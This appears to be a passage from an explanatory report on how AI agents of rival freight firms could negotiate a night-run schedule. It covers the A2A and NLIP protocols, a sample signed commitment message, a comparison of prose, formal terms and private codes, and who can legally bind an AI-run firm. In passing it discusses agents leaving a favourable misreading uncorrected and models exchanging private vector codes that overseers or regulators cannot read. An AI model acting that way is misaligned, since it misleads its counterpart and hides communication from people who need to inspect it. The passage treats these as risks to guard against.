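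The designers expect language models to translate between prose and each organisation's own records. Ecma International's slide presentation *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) gives an example in which an agent describes itself to a registry as "idempotent", meaning that repeating one of its operations has no further effect. The registry's model records the opposite and repeats its understanding back, and the agent corrects it. FIPA's `inform` did not provide for the receiver to repeat its understanding back.

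Repeating a message back works well when both sides want an accurate record. But if South misread an offer in a way that favoured North, North might not correct the mistake. NLIP requires a reply to the first message but doesn't require the receiver to say how it understood that message, so two firms would have to agree to do this themselves.

The same slides call A2A a single-vendor protocol, although Google had given it away in 2025. They also suggest using NLIP to connect groups of agents that use different protocols internally, so NLIP and A2A needn't compete.

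### One exchange between North and South

Suppose North and South have discussed a schedule with 10 night runs. In its last message, North's agent repeats the whole argument and adds a promise for South to accept. The content of that A2A message could look like this, with the hashes and signature shortened.

```
{
  "messageId": "north-0042",
  "taskId": "schedule-3",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "extensions": ["urn:example:depot-talks:1"],
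  "parts": [{
    "data": {
      "moves": [
        {"id": 1, "by": "North", "act": "propose",
         "terms": {"maxNightRuns": 10, "nightStarts": "22:00"}},
        {"id": 2, "by": "North", "act": "since", "supports": 1,
         "text": "Night runs shorten the gate queue",
         "evidence": {"record": "council gate counter, weeks 1-12",
                      "hash": "9f2c..."}},
        {"id": 3, "by": "South", "act": "why", "challenges": 2,
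         "text": "Week 7 was a holiday. Why count it?"},
        {"id": 4, "by": "North", "act": "since", "answers": 3,
         "text": "The queue is still shorter without week 7",
         "evidence": {"record": "same counter, without week 7",
                      "hash": "41ab..."}}
      ],
      "commitment": {
        "debtor": "North",
        "creditor": "South",
        "promise": "keep to the terms in move 1",
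        "condition": "South opens its loading bays to North",
        "acceptBy": "2026-11-06T12:00:00Z",
        "expires": "2027-04-30T22:00:00Z",
        "breachTest": "council gate counter",
        "remedy": "North pays South 10 for each week of breach",
        "authority": "North mandate 12",
        "signature": "c07e..."
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A2A supplies only the outer layer.

| Fields | Who defines them | What they settle |
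|---|---|---|
| `messageId`, `taskId`, `role`, `parts`, `data` | A2A | Which message this is, which task it belongs to, which side sent it and where the content goes |
| `extensions` | A2A supplies the field, and the firms write the rules it refers to | Which set of rules applies |
| `moves`, `id`, `by`, `act`, `text`, `supports`, `challenges`, `answers` | The firms | What counts as a reason or a challenge, and who must reply |
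| `terms` | The firms | What the proposal means, including when night starts |
| `evidence` | The firms | Which record supports a claim and how to identify it |
| Everything under `commitment` | The firms, within the law | Who owes what, until when, how to detect a breach, what follows and who authorised the promise |

Software that follows A2A would deliver this message even if the `data` field held unrelated content. NLIP could also carry the message as structured data, and an Agora protocol document could define its fields. With any of the three, the firms would have to write the rules requiring an answer to `why`.

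North would earn 8 more a week by breaking its promise and making 30 night runs. The payment of 10 therefore deters North only if the gate counter detects more than four breaches in five and South can collect the money.

### Prose, formal languages and private codes

This message mixes a formal structure with short pieces of prose. The firms could also use only the structure, only prose, or a code that no person can read. A language model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers, as it works, and two models could in principle exchange these directly.

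| Language | What it can express | Ambiguity | Cost | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Nearly anything people can discuss | High | A language model has to process each message | People can read it but may disagree about its meaning |
| Formal language | Only what its vocabulary covers | Low, if both sides share the definitions | Cheap to run, expensive to design | Software can check each message against the rules |
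| Formal terms with prose reasons | Nearly anything, though new terms need new fields | Low for the terms, higher for the reasons | In between | Software can check the terms, and people can read the reasons |
| Private codes or vectors | Possibly detail that prose would lose | Hard for outsiders to judge | Possibly low, if the models are compatible | An arbitrator would need a translation and a reason to trust it |

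Prose is most useful when the parties don't yet know what they need to discuss. A fixed form that covers only night runs has no field for suggesting that North pay for soundproofing. Once the firms know the issues, formal terms are safer, and the supply-chain trials suggest that the firms would lose few deals by dropping prose.

Private codes are a poor choice between rivals. They aren't reliably short. Marro and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which neural networks that developed their own code tended to use longer messages. To exchange vectors, rivals would also need access to each other's models or a translator between them, whereas A2A was designed for agents that don't expose their internals. The case for vectors is strongest inside one organisation, where a single owner controls both models, but even there a regulator investigating a price-fixing deal would have little to read.

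A mixture of formal terms and prose therefore seems best for deals between AI organisations. The firms should agree in advance that the formal terms take precedence if the two conflict. Otherwise North could promise 10 night runs in one field and weaken that promise with a sentence about "reasonable flexibility" in another.

### Who can bind an AI-run organisation

The signature in North's message shows that someone used North's key, but not that North had allowed its agent to make this promise. A2A requires servers to check a caller's credentials, but each server decides what that caller may do. Those permissions control whether North's agent can use South's service. South can't learn from them whether the agent can commit North's money.

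The "authorisation required" state doesn't solve this problem either. It suits an agent that needs its client's approval before deleting the client's files. If South's agent needs approval from South's own managers, it has to contact them separately.

An AI system generally isn't a legal person, so it can't owe South anything itself. The legal question is whether its promise counts as North's. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. In 2024, the United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. However, the other side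 can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it.

Official papers from 2025 and 2026 have mostly raised questions or given advice. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper on AI that considered gaps in liability and whether some AI systems might one day have legal personality, but didn't propose reforms. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to decide when a human must approve an action.

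Under rules like UNCITRAL's, North would probably have to honour a promise of 10 night runs even if its owners never saw the message. If North's agent offered South all of North's lorries for nothing, South would have trouble claiming it took the offer seriously. Many cases fall between these two, so South should ask for a mandate before the talks begin. This is a signed statement in which North sets out which promises its agent can make, up to what value and until when. South also needs a way to check that North hasn't withdrawn it.

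A mandate protects South from an agent without authority, but North's other agents still have to keep the promise. North could let its negotiating agent sign only after its scheduling software has loaded the new limit. If five freight firms adopt a collective target for quieter nights, there may be no single body obliged to meet it. Each firm could make its own commitment, or they could set up a company or association with the power to sign for all of them.

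### Rules the firms must add

None of these protocols requires agents to answer each other's reasons. The firms could write the rules of a persuasion game, including a duty to answer every `why`, into an A2A extension or an Agora document. Agents could then reject a message that broke the format, but software would have more trouble telling whether the reply in move 4 was a real answer.

Hashes and signatures help with checking, but only by showing where a record came from and whether it has changed since. North could sign a false queue reading and its hash would match, so South still needs access to the council's counter.

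A2A and NLIP can both transmit a promise, but neither provides a penalty for breaking it. The remedy in North's message depends on a court, an arbitrator or money that North has deposited in advance. The protocols also don't specify how an AI organisation gets its members to honour the deal, and the agents in the Agora trial were individual programs rather than teams acting as firms.

None of the messages has to mention the residents. Ecma International lists "ethical-by-design principles" among the subjects of NLIP's security standard, and *Security profiles for Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) sets requirements that agents must meet if they claim to conform. But these apply to individual agents, and a well-secured agent could still agree to 30 night runs.

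South is the only creditor in North's message, so the two firms could agree at any time to replace 10 night runs with 30. If the message also named the council as a creditor, the firms would need the council's consent.
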